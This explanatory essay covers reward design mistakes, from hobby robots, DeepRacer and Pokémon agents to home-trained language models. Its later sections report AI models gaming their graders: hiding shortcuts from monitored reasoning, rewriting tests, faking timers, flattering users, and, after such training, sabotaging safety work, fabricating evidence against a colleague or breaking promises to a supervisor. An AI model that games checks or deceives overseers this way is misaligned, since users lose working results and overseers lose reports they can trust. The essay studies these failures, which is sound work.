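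In Pursuit, 15 of the 16 students succeeded, mostly by rewarding the predators for moving towards the prey. In Mario, 11 of the 16 produced an agent that did worse than one without any added rewards. The equivalent idea in Mario is to reward him for moving right, towards the princess, but he also has to avoid enemies and gaps. Students with much the same background had a failure rate of 6% in Pursuit and 69% in Mario, a larger difference than any of these studies found between trained and untrained people.

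All three experts improved on the basic agent in their own game. However, there was only one expert for each game, and he could take as long as he liked. The Mario expert spent about two hours on his rewards, and his agent trained for 200,000 games, while the students' Mario agents trained for 7,500. Some of the students' rewards might have helped with more training. A low score in this study can mean that a reward slowed the agent's learning rather than encouraged the wrong behaviour.

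The experts' comments suggest that experience may help people stop early. The Mario expert found that his rewards got worse the more time he spent on them, and his best was the first or second he tried. The Pursuit expert tested about a dozen and didn't improve on his first. Two people's recollections are weak evidence, but they fit what happened in Hungry Thirsty, where participants kept adding rewards to a task that didn't need them.

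The studies also define expertise differently, so the same student could have counted as an expert in one and a non-expert in another. Rosenfeld and colleagues treated students who had taken an advanced AI course as non-experts, while Booth and colleagues accepted a course as proof of expertise if it covered reinforcement learning in depth.

### Praise that creates a loop

People with and without training both seem to have a habit of judging each step by itself. Booth and colleagues point out that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had found the same short-term view in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving them rewards. One explanation, from the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues, is that people often use rewards to communicate. Someone who praises a dog for a step in the right direction is telling it that it has understood, and expects it to carry on.

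A learning program doesn't treat praise as a message. Suppose a hobbyist wants a robot dog to walk ten steps to its basket and gives it one point for every step towards the basket and nothing for a step away. If it walks straight there, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, its return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ ≈ 9.6

If it instead steps forwards and backwards for ever, it earns a point on every second step:

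1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50

The robot gets about five times as much reward if it never arrives. The owner of a real dog would notice the pacing and stop praising it, but the robot will keep getting reward for pacing until somebody changes the reward function.

The hobbyist could fix this by taking away a point for each step back. Pacing would then be worth about 0.5, less than walking to the basket. This requires no advanced mathematics, but the hobbyist has to think about the whole journey rather than whether each step deserves praise. In Hungry Thirsty, most people with training didn't do this either. The evidence that amateurs and experts make similar kinds of mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence about how often each group makes them.

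### Writing an objective and noticing that it is wrong

Between 17% and 67% of the trained participants in Hungry Thirsty failed, depending on the layout and size of the grid. In the video and household-robot studies, mostly untrained participants got between 33% and 53% of their rewards or prioritised goals wrong. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether either group does better, but both groups make enough mistakes that neither can rely on getting an objective right without checking it.

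The studies measure what people submit after working alone, so even the PhD students had no colleague to review their work. How often a bad objective stays in use depends on two things:

P(bad objective stays in use) = P(wrong) × P(nobody notices, if wrong)

Suppose a professional and a hobbyist both write a wrong objective half the time. If the professional's colleagues and tests catch nine out of ten errors, 5% of the professional's objectives will be wrong and stay in use. If the hobbyist catches four out of ten, the figure is 30%. These numbers are invented to show how a sixfold difference could arise between two people who write objectives equally well. No study has measured the share of errors that get caught for both groups.

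There is some evidence that people can recognise the effects of an objective more easily than they can write one. Rani and colleagues gave another 15 people a finished reward function and asked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. But these objectives were all correct and written by someone else. People probably find it harder to spot a flaw in their own objective, because they already have a particular behaviour in mind.

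The household-robot study supports this concern. Users of the goals-only interface rated their confidence at 4.05 out of 5 on average, although 40% of their programs were wrong. They had been able to watch simulations of the robot from random starting positions, so their ratings had some basis. Confidence was lowest for the interface with the most errors, which suggests people had some sense of how well they were doing. The published averages don't show whether people with wrong programs were less confident than the others.

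People with training can also misjudge their own work. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They used three standard learning algorithms to test every reward function these participants had tried. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded one that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. The researchers call this overfitting, because a reward function can work with the algorithm its author used and fail with another.

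An agent trained for a million steps with one participant's first reward function spent about 138,000 of them without hunger. The participant then submitted a reward function with much larger numbers, and an agent trained with the same algorithm spent only about 1,000 steps without hunger. The 68% figure may exaggerate the problem, because participants who tried several reward functions had many chances to meet the definition. Some may also have chosen well for the algorithm and settings they were using.

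Designers who notice an error still need time to fix it. The students who worked on Mario could see a graph of their agent's performance and a report on the basic agent they had to beat, so many of them probably knew they were failing. They had 45 minutes in total, and each test took up to half a minute. When Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how much more time would have improved their agents, the average answer was 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Hobbyists have no such deadline, but they also have nobody to give them a basic agent's results for comparison.

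### An accidental penalty at Google

Professionals with far more resources also make mistakes that are simple to describe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

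Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who tracked only those terms would have concluded that the penalty was working.

Google also examined the solutions and found that features associated with shortcuts had become 26% more common, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

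In a similar comparison run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that the penalty taught the model not to mention shortcuts. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might also have happened in ordinary training.

A single published error can't show how often Google's staff make such mistakes, and companies don't publish all of them. The case is more useful as an example of what it takes to notice one. Google could compare what the model wrote with what it did, and then compare one training run with another. A hobbyist training a model on a gaming computer could make the same mistake with a few lines of code that search the whole output for forbidden words. If the hobbyist's only check is a count of those words, they will see steady improvement.

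## What goes wrong in hobby robots and game-playing programs?

A bad reward is easier to notice in a robot or game-playing program than in a language model, because the builder can watch the robot or program act. In most documented cases, the builder saw odd behavior, found the part of the reward that caused it, changed that part and trained again. These cases show which mistakes people make but not how often they make them, because people mostly post amusing failures. A robot that drives backwards gets more attention than one that learns nothing after a week of training.

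### Robots that drive backwards or in circles

In an early case, described in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran a standard learning algorithm on a robot built from a Lego kit and rewarded it for staying on a marked path. None of the robot's three possible actions kept it still, so following the path seemed to be the only way to keep earning reward. But alternating two of the actions moved it slowly backwards in a zigzag. The robot learned to drive along the first straight stretch, zigzag back and set off again, without ever reaching a bend. Vamplew couldn't reward progress along the path because the robot's sensors couldn't measure it, and instead added a reward for choosing the forward action.

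In 2018 a hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh described a similar result on Twitter. The hobbyist had connected a neural network to a Roomba, a commercial robot vacuum cleaner, with a reward for speed and a penalty for each hit its bumper sensors registered. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back. It presumably still hit the furniture, but without being penalized. This case is less certain than Vamplew's, because the post is only a few sentences long, with no mention of a fix.

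An accelerometer removes this blind spot because it registers a jolt from any direction. Another hobbyist fitted one to a small robot that steered by camera around an apartment. The robot's only reward signal was a penalty for each collision. It learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do indefinitely without a collision if it had enough space. The builder then limited how sharply the robot could change its steering and added a penalty that grew until it drove straight. After that, it drove smoothly and avoided some of the obstacles.

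Teaching material can contain the same gap. In ETCHK's *Unit 10*, a robotics lesson for elementary schools, the robot earns more reward the faster it goes and loses some if it stops or reverses. But a robot that drives fast in a circle might earn as much as one that crosses the room.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what an agent should achieve, not how it should achieve it, but this is hard to do on cheap hardware. If a robot can't measure the result, its designer has to reward how it drives instead, and each new rule about driving can leave another loophole.

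### A DeepRacer reward, line by line

DeepRacer, Amazon's small self-driving race car, has much better information, at least in its simulator. The simulator can tell the reward function how fast the car is going, which way it is facing and what percentage of the lap it has completed. The centre-line reward that AWS offers as an example uses none of this. In condensed form, it looks like this:

```
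def reward_function(params):
    d = params["distance_from_center"]
    w = params["track_width"]
    if d <= 0.10 * w: return 1.0
    if d <= 0.25 * w: return 0.5
    if d <= 0.50 * w: return 0.1
    return 0.001
```

The second and third lines read the two measurements. On a track 80 cm wide, the three reward bands end 8, 20 and 40 cm from the centre. The last line gives almost no reward to a car that has probably left the track. No line rewards the car for moving forward or finishing.

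Suppose a run ends when the car completes a lap. A direct lap takes 150 steps and a weaving lap takes 200, and both cars stay in the central strip. A third car keeps driving in a circle 60 cm across, centred on the middle of the track. It passes through all three bands and averages about 0.37 points a step. The table shows each car's return.

| Behaviour | Centre-line reward, γ = 0.99 | Centre-line reward, γ = 0.999 | Progress reward, γ = 0.99 |
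|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lap | 78 | 139 | 52 |
| Weaving lap | 87 | 181 | 43 |
| Endless circles | 37 | 372 | about 0 |

Weaving beats the direct lap at both values of γ because the car earns another point for every extra step it takes to finish. Circling comes last at 0.99 but first at 0.999, where distant rewards keep more of their value. In the final column, the car instead earns one point for each per cent of the lap it gains and loses one for each per cent it loses. A lap is then worth 100 points before discounting, however long it takes, so the fastest car does best.

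The centre-line reward works better in practice than these numbers suggest. Hochschule Kaiserslautern's *AWS DeepRacer* describes a university project in which a car trained for a few hours with AWS's ready-made rewards could complete a time trial without leaving the track. One likely reason is that the car normally can't stop or reverse, so staying near the centre line usually takes it round the track. The project also found that these rewards didn't lead to good lap times, which is what one would expect from the table.

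Weaving is a common complaint among DeepRacer users. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AWS DeepRacer*, an account of racing the physical cars in 2024, reports that most models swing from left to right on the straights. Weaving lengthens the drive and may bring the car into the next bend in a way it can't handle. Towards Data Science's *AWS DeepRacer* suggests penalizing extreme steering angles.

Adding conditions to a reward can also backfire. In *Trained an AWS DeepRacer Robot Car using Reinforcement Learning*, on GitHub, a user describes trying to control too many things at once and splitting the reward into many separate conditions. The total reward went up during training, but the car didn't learn the best way round the track. To fix this, the user simplified the reward and trained again.

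### Healing, pacing and staring at water in Pokémon Red

Games offer far more to measure than toy robots do, which makes it tempting to write long lists of rewards. In 2023 the programmer Peter Whidden published a video about training an agent to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a world, collects creatures and makes them fight. The video has more than 7.5 million views.

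Whidden wanted the agent to explore, so the agent earned a point whenever the screen looked different enough from earlier screens. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent would stop and stare at water because the animation kept changing the pixels. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger change. The agent also ran away from every fight because fighting showed it nothing new, so Whidden added a reward for the combined level of its Pokémon. When the agent put a Pokémon into storage, the combined level fell and the agent lost a lot of reward at once. It began to avoid the building where this had happened, which is also where Pokémon heal. Whidden then changed the reward to count only increases in the combined level.

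Whidden later worked with researchers on a more systematic version. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) gave their agent 2 points for each event, such as winning a battle against a trainer, and 0.005 for each new place. They also rewarded levels and healing. Healing earned 2.5 points times the fraction of a Pokémon's health that was restored, so restoring 80% of one Pokémon's health earned as much as an event, and the agent could earn this again after the next injury.

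The healing reward did little harm when the agent started the game with the Pokémon Squirtle. Those agents healed about 13 times a game and reached the second gym's city in 85% of games. Agents that started with Bulbasaur healed about 399 times a game and never reached the city. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and the wild Zubats in a cave along the way have a similar one, so the two could fight almost endlessly while the agent collected healing rewards. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, Bulbasaur agents reached the city in 26% of games, while Squirtle agents completed slightly fewer of the game's milestones. A hobbyist who had tested the reward only with Squirtle would have had no reason to remove it.

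Discounting caused an error that is harder to spot by watching. When agents could choose their first Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, which was one button press closer, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, the first gym leader. With a discount factor of 0.997, receiving a 2-point reward one step later reduces its value by 0.006 points. The 2 points for beating Brock are over 3,000 steps away, so they are worth only about 0.0002 when the agent chooses. Saving one button press therefore counts for about 25 times as much as the reward for beating Brock.

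Copying a reward value from somebody else's project is also risky. Whidden's agent did well with an exploration reward ten times as large as the one Pleines and colleagues used, in games that always lasted 81,920 steps. Pleines and colleagues' games started at 10,240 steps and became longer as the agent completed events. When they tried the larger reward, the share of games in which the agent beat Brock fell from 99% to 4%.

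In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents to play the opening minutes of the same game on a single computer. Their early agents paced between two tiles, pressed the same button repeatedly, or turned on the spot. Their final reward still includes 0.2 points for each tile moved. Without penalties, a hundred steps of pacing would earn 20 points from this term alone, as much as reaching the tall grass where wild Pokémon appear.

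To stop agents from looping, Mudireddy and Patibandla added small penalties for returning to the same tile and for repeating the same actions. Larger penalties had made training collapse. They also removed two menu buttons, one of which an agent had learned to use to save the game whenever it got downstairs. The share of games with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%, in samples of 1,000 games. Some of this drop was to be expected, because more than ten visits to a tile counted as a loop and the penalties started after three. The finished agents left the house in about 65% of games, but Mudireddy and Patibandla don't give a figure for agents without the penalties, so it is unclear how much the penalties helped with the task itself.

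Some builders change the game instead of the reward. Rubinstein's *The Environment* describes a follow-up to Whidden's project that simplified the game as much as possible and guaranteed the agent a particular Pokémon. This avoids adding another reward for the agent to exploit, but the agent may not be able to play the ordinary game.

### What physical hardware adds

A hobbyist can try far more reward functions in a game than on a real robot. Pleines and colleagues' version of Pokémon ran at about 392 decisions a second, so a million decisions take about 43 minutes. The camera-steered robot in the apartment made ten decisions a second and would need almost 28 hours of driving, plus time to recharge. The driving also wears out motors and gears, especially early on, when many of the robot's movements are random.

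Some mistakes also do damage that a restart can't undo. Many robot vacuums have their bumpers and stair sensors near the front, so a vacuum that has learned to reverse could fall down a staircase. The builder of the apartment robot reduced the danger by limiting its speed to about 40 cm a second and making it back away and turn round after every collision.

Blind spots are harder to plan for. Smart and Kaelbling (2002) point out that robot sensors are very different from human ones, and that programmers who misunderstand them write control code that fails. They hoped a robot that learned from its own observations would depend less on its programmer's assumptions. The Roomba case shows that the reward can still contain such an assumption. The hobbyist no longer had to program the steering, but still treated "no bumper signal" as "no collision".

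Newer kits make training easier but don't remove this problem. *BricksRL* (Dittert, Moens and De Fabritiis) connects Lego robots by Bluetooth to a computer that does the learning, whereas Vamplew had to run the algorithm on the robot itself. The computer can handle much larger networks, but it still receives only what the robot's sensors measure. LeRobot users who choose rewards over demonstrations can train a program to judge from camera images whether the arm has succeeded, but the arm could then exploit anything the camera can't see.

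Training in a simulator saves wear on the machine, but the policy may depend on details that the real machine doesn't share. HKU SPACE AI Hub lists this as one theory of why DeepRacer cars weave, so the weaving could come from the reward, the steering or both. If the car also weaves when the policy is run in the simulator again, the real car's steering can't be the only cause. Training on the real machine has limits too, since the apartment robot failed to avoid obstacles it hadn't seen and was sensitive to changes in daylight.

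### Cheating in Rocket League

Nexto, a bot that plays the online game Rocket League, is the best-known case of a hobby program harming strangers, though the harm didn't involve a bad reward. In Rocket League, players use cars to hit a ball into a goal. The developers of RLGym, a free tool that lets hobbyists train programs to play the game, used it to build Nexto. *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League* reports that Nexto's reward used measurements such as the car's speed, its distance from the ball and where it touched the ball. Nexto practised against itself for the equivalent of about 250,000 hours, and its developers estimated that it played as well as the top 1% of players.

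RLGym doesn't allow its bots to play online, but in January 2023 people began to meet one of them, Nexto, in ranked Rocket League matches. In a discussion quoted by Kotaku, one of RLGym's authors said that somebody had taken Nexto from its public repository and written a separate tool for playing online. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* quotes the same author as saying Nexto had been "exceptionally hard to make". A player quoted by Kotaku called the cheating tool "scary easy to install and use", and hardly any of the cheaters would have needed to know how to write a reward function.

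This was misuse of a system that worked. One way to tell misuse from misalignment is to ask whether a better reward would have prevented the harm. It would have with the Roomba, but it would only have made Nexto a stronger cheating tool. Nexto did play kickoffs badly, but if anything this flaw helped the people who had to play against it. RLGym's author had seen several bots learn kickoffs early in training and then lose the skill as the rest of their game improved.

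The remedies therefore limited access to the bots. Psyonix, the studio that makes Rocket League, asked the RLGym team not to release any more bots that strong for the time being, and banned accounts that had used them. The team decided to share its next bot only within a small group. The problem continued, and in April 2026 Rocket League (2026) announced that everyone who plays online on a PC must run anti-cheat software. It also promised more frequent bans and more accurate bot detection. As GamingOnLinux's *Rocket League is adding Easy Anti-Cheat* (2026) explains, players can't use mods (add-ons made by other players) while the software is running, so the requirement also restricts honest players.

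### How serious the known harm is

Psyonix told PC Gamer in 2023 that "a small number of players" were using the bot Nexto in ranked games. OECD's *AI Bots Used for Cheating in Rocket League Competitive Matches* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the harm as unfair competition and frustration among players. Insider Gaming reported that a professional player, Vatira, later complained to followers that bots and network attacks were ruining ranked matches. It isn't clear whether those bots had learned to play or followed fixed scripts.

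The misaligned robots and Pokémon agents caused even less harm. Their builders reported bumps, poor lap times and lost training time. The lost time can be considerable, since one run in Pleines and colleagues' project took about 36 hours. None reported an injury or damage to anyone else's property, but this is weak evidence that such accidents don't happen, because a builder whose robot caused one would have good reason not to post about it. The machines' small size is more reassuring, since a Lego robot or a 1/18-scale car can't do much damage even with a very bad reward.

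## What goes wrong when hobbyists train language models?

A language model produces thousands of answers during training. A hobbyist can read only a few of them and mostly relies on a graph of the average score, which can rise even when the grader measures the wrong thing.

### One training step, worked out

Unsloth's *Tutorial* takes a beginner through the whole process. The user opens a ready-made notebook on Google's free Colab service and clicks "Run all". The default task is solving grade-school maths problems, and Unsloth has already chosen five reward functions for it. Unsloth recommends at least 300 training steps, which may take half an hour, and estimates that Colab's free graphics card can train models with up to 16 billion parameters.

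A hobbyist who isn't interested in maths can swap in other questions and another grader. Unsloth's example is an assistant that answers emails. A reply earns one point each for a required keyword, the recipient's name, a signature block and an exact match with an ideal reply. It loses a point for being too long.

Suppose a customer named Ana emails a shop to ask whether it will replace a kettle that broke under warranty, and the required keyword is "warranty". The model writes four replies, and the grader scores each one. As with the recipe assistant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns each score into a weight by subtracting the group's mean, here 2, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.82.

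| Reply | Keyword | Name | Signature | Length | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to replace the kettle, no signature | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agrees and explains the returns process at length | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Thanks Ana for asking about her warranty, and nothing else | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 3 | +1.22 |
| "Yes, we'll send you a new one", with a signature | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1.22 |

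GRPO gives every word of a reply the same weight. Training therefore encourages the only reply that doesn't answer Ana's question and discourages the plainest reply that does. A word-for-word copy of the ideal reply would have scored 4, but the model is very unlikely to write one by chance.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes the weights larger when nearly all the answers in a group fail or nearly all succeed. If one answer in eight passes a test by cheating and the rest fail, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If four of the eight pass, each gets only about 0.9. Training therefore reinforces a cheating answer most strongly while cheating is still rare, when a hobbyist who reads a few samples is least likely to come across it.

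### What homemade graders reward

Many graders give points for format, because a program has to find an answer before it can check it. A personal blog, *Training LLMs to Think*, illustrates this with the question "What is 7 * 6?" The right answer, 42, earns 4 points in the right format but loses 2 in the wrong one, while the wrong answer 41 earns 1 point in the right format. Training favours the 4-point answer when it is among the model's answers, but if the model produces only the other two, training favours 41 over 42.

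The blog post *Binary Beats Tiered* tests whether such partial credit helps. The blogger trained a model with half a billion parameters on school maths, using free Colab hardware. One grader gave a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The other gave up to 8 points, including some for format and for being close. If the right answer was 72, a neatly formatted 71 earned about 2.8 points, nearly as much as the 3.2 for an unformatted 72.

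The model trained with the simple grader answered 35.9% of 660 test questions correctly, and the one trained with the detailed grader answered 33.2%. The blogger concludes that the simple grader worked better, but three later runs with identical settings ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%, so chance could explain the difference. Both graders ignored any text after the number. A longer run brought the score to 49.7%, but the model still added a stray Chinese character to the end of an answer.

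Tests of computer code have more serious gaps, because the model writes a program that runs alongside the grader. Unsloth offers a free notebook that trains gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model with about 20 billion parameters, to write faster code for multiplying matrices. According to Unsloth's *RL Reward Hacking*, the model's code changed the timing function to report zero time, reused stored results, and called libraries that were already fast. Unsloth responded by clearing stored data between runs, blocking access to shared variables, and checking which libraries the code imported. A hobbyist who writes a speed test from scratch would have to anticipate each of these tricks.

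A second language model can judge answers without counting keywords, but it still needs instructions. Unsloth suggests a rule that deducts 3 points if an answer sounds too robotic. Under that rule, a blunt but correct reply scores 3 points lower than a warm but wrong one. Small models can also learn to exploit a reward for pleasing people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a medical chat environment that partly rewarded flattery and induced reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model used in Unsloth's beginner notebooks.

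### Cheating learned from other people's data

Hobbyists can download training environments, which combine tasks with tests, and example answers from stronger models instead of writing their own. Both can contain mistakes that the hobbyist didn't make.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models with 3 to 8 billion parameters solve a problem or only pass its test. The task is a number puzzle, such as using 3, 5 and 7 once each to make 38. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle by writing 3 + 5 × 7, but it can also change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that every answer passes. Training rewarded the model for passing the test, while the researchers separately recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

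Only two of the eight models learned to cheat from this training alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the puzzle. The other six got better at the puzzles despite the flawed test, which is encouraging for hobbyists with imperfect graders.

The results changed when the models first learned from worked examples, as is common before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find a solution. After training on these examples, the models still hardly ever cheated. But after reinforcement learning, two previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in over 96% of their final answers.

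Some models were less easily affected. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't cheat, and Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time. But in a further experiment with 2,000 examples, Llama 3.2 3B cheated about 80% of the time when at least 5% of the examples were cheats. When the cheats were removed before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated and had the best true score of any version. Finding the cheats requires checking the answers themselves, because every cheat had passed the test.

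Public training data for coding models includes wrong solutions that passed their tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined recorded attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs. One set, SWE-smith, was used to train an open 32-billion-parameter coding model and included only attempts whose fixes had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these fixes alongside the correct ones. About 19% behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the bug report described, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second public set. One fix detected the exact case that the test used, and another removed security checks from a login system.

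These rates are several times the 1.2% that was enough to prime the puzzle models, but the examples aren't equivalent. All of o4-mini's cheats tampered with the files, whereas some of the wrong bug fixes may be honest mistakes, which wouldn't teach a model to look for loopholes. Rajan doesn't claim to know how the wrong fixes affect training, and cites one experiment in which leaky tests changed results on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points. Still, researchers assembled both sets, so a hobbyist who downloads one may be training on professionals' errors.

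### Small models in grid games

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a hobbyist's project. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO, with groups of four attempts, to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds. These small games from 2017 keep two scores. The model trains on one, and a second, hidden score measures what the designer wanted.

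In a boat race, the model is supposed to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In another game, a shortcut runs through a forbidden square, and the visible score includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present.

| Game and model | Visible score after training | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 7 and 14 billion parameters | about 22 | near 0 |
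| Absent supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

The boat agents learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, with no comparable gap between them, so training on the visible score produced the gap. In the supervisor game, the larger model did better on both scores, but the gap stayed at about 15 points. The 14-billion-parameter runs in these two games ended before training had fully settled, so their scores might have changed with more training.

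Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. The models could read the map well enough to head straight for the nearest reward. If a model does that in all four attempts in a group, none contains a full lap, so GRPO has no better behavior to reinforce.

Several plausible remedies failed. Scoring individual steps made no difference, nor did showing the model more of its own history. Prompting the model to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the cheating, and one ten times as large made the text incoherent. A hobbyist who notices such a loop may therefore be unable to fix it by changing the training settings.

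A third game shows that a model can learn unintended behavior even when the visible score matches the designer's aim. The model had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into water. It lost a point for each step, so an attempt that ended quickly in the water scored better than one that wandered around without finding the goal. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, while one run at 14 billion learned to reach the goal.

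The experiment is harsher than most home projects in one respect, because its prompts left out the purpose of the games, which most hobbyists would include. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, without further training, to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of about 50. The instruction seems to help, but the score was still less than half the maximum.

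### Does learned cheating spread?

The evidence suggests that cheating learned on number puzzles often spreads to similar tasks, so a hobbyist who tolerates it on puzzles may see it elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues gave their puzzle-trained models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. Among solutions that passed these tests, the share produced by cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On the puzzles the models had changed the test, but here they wrote the expected answers directly into their code.

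Mia Taylor and colleagues had found a similar spread in 2025 with School of Reward Hacks, a collection of mostly harmless tasks with exploitable marking rules. One task, for example, gives a thank-you note points for phrases like "grateful". Models trained to copy such exploits also used exploits in new tasks, and some began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The effect varies by model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models trained on exploit examples without asking them to look for exploits. GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

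The more worrying possibility is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025 after teaching Claude models about ways to cheat, through prompts or specially written documents, and then training them on programming tasks where the cheats worked. The models later sabotaged safety work and cooperated with malicious users in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks.

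Hobbyists can't train Claude, but in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two of which (Olmo 7B and gpt-oss-20b) are small enough to train at home. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings. In the most misaligned of these runs, the models misbehaved in only about 4% to 6% of cases, averaged over six tests.

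The averages combine tests with very different results. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by inventing evidence against a colleague. Olmo 7B did this 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another, after learning about the cheats from about 70,000 artificial documents. The two gpt-oss models didn't learn to cheat from those documents. Olmo 7B's misbehaviour also rose slightly in a comparison run where no cheats worked, so cheating may not explain the whole increase in its average.

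gpt-oss-20b also gave a milder result in Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. After training in exploitable programming environments, its rate of cheating on a set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Extreme misalignment stayed near zero, and harmful actions in simulated office work became only slightly more common. This is the same model that changed the timer in Unsloth's free notebook.

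Experiments on larger models are also inconclusive. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, after describing two ways to cheat. The versions that learned to cheat became more misaligned across a range of tests, while versions trained with the loopholes closed did not. A prompt that described cheating as acceptable during training prevented the broader misalignment but not the cheating. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports no such general effect in a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0% on the paper's main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive about its use of tools as training continued.

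The findings may differ partly because the models learned about cheating in different ways. Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny all described the cheats to their models beforehand. A hobbyist with a carelessly written grader normally wouldn't do this, so the highest rates of wider misbehaviour probably overstate the risk from hobbyist training.

### Siding with the grader

Beyond specific tricks, a model can also learn a more general habit of doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. This is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever the grader's criteria match the user's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

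In one experiment, researchers made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training. One copy learned from invented documents that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy taught that graders reward completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

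Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model six times the size of gpt-oss-20b. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version trained to exploit tests. A hobbyist could not train either model on a gaming computer, and a small model may not know enough about its own training to form useful expectations about a grader. The result is more relevant to the models hobbyists may be able to train in a few years.

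### Do home-trained models matter?

One can reasonably argue that these problems aren't worth worrying about, because most home-trained models are probably weak, short-lived and used by one person. The half-billion-parameter maths model doubled its original score but still got half of its grade-school problems wrong, so people are unlikely to rely on it. Its maker also spent time on more ordinary mistakes, such as a length limit that had cut off about 15% of the training examples, including the hardest ones.

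Unsloth's tutorial includes a command that uploads the finished model to Hugging Face, where anybody can download it. Hugging Face's download counts, like those for the training libraries, are a poor guide to how many people use a model or library, and they don't separate models trained with homemade graders from the rest.

Hobbyist training can more easily cause harm when it starts from a capable model. A hobbyist who trains gpt-oss-20b starts with a model built by professionals and may add only a ten-line grader. The finished model can be good enough to answer real emails but have learned to leave out what the sender asked for. Even if only one person uses it, it can harm the people who receive its replies, who didn't choose the model.

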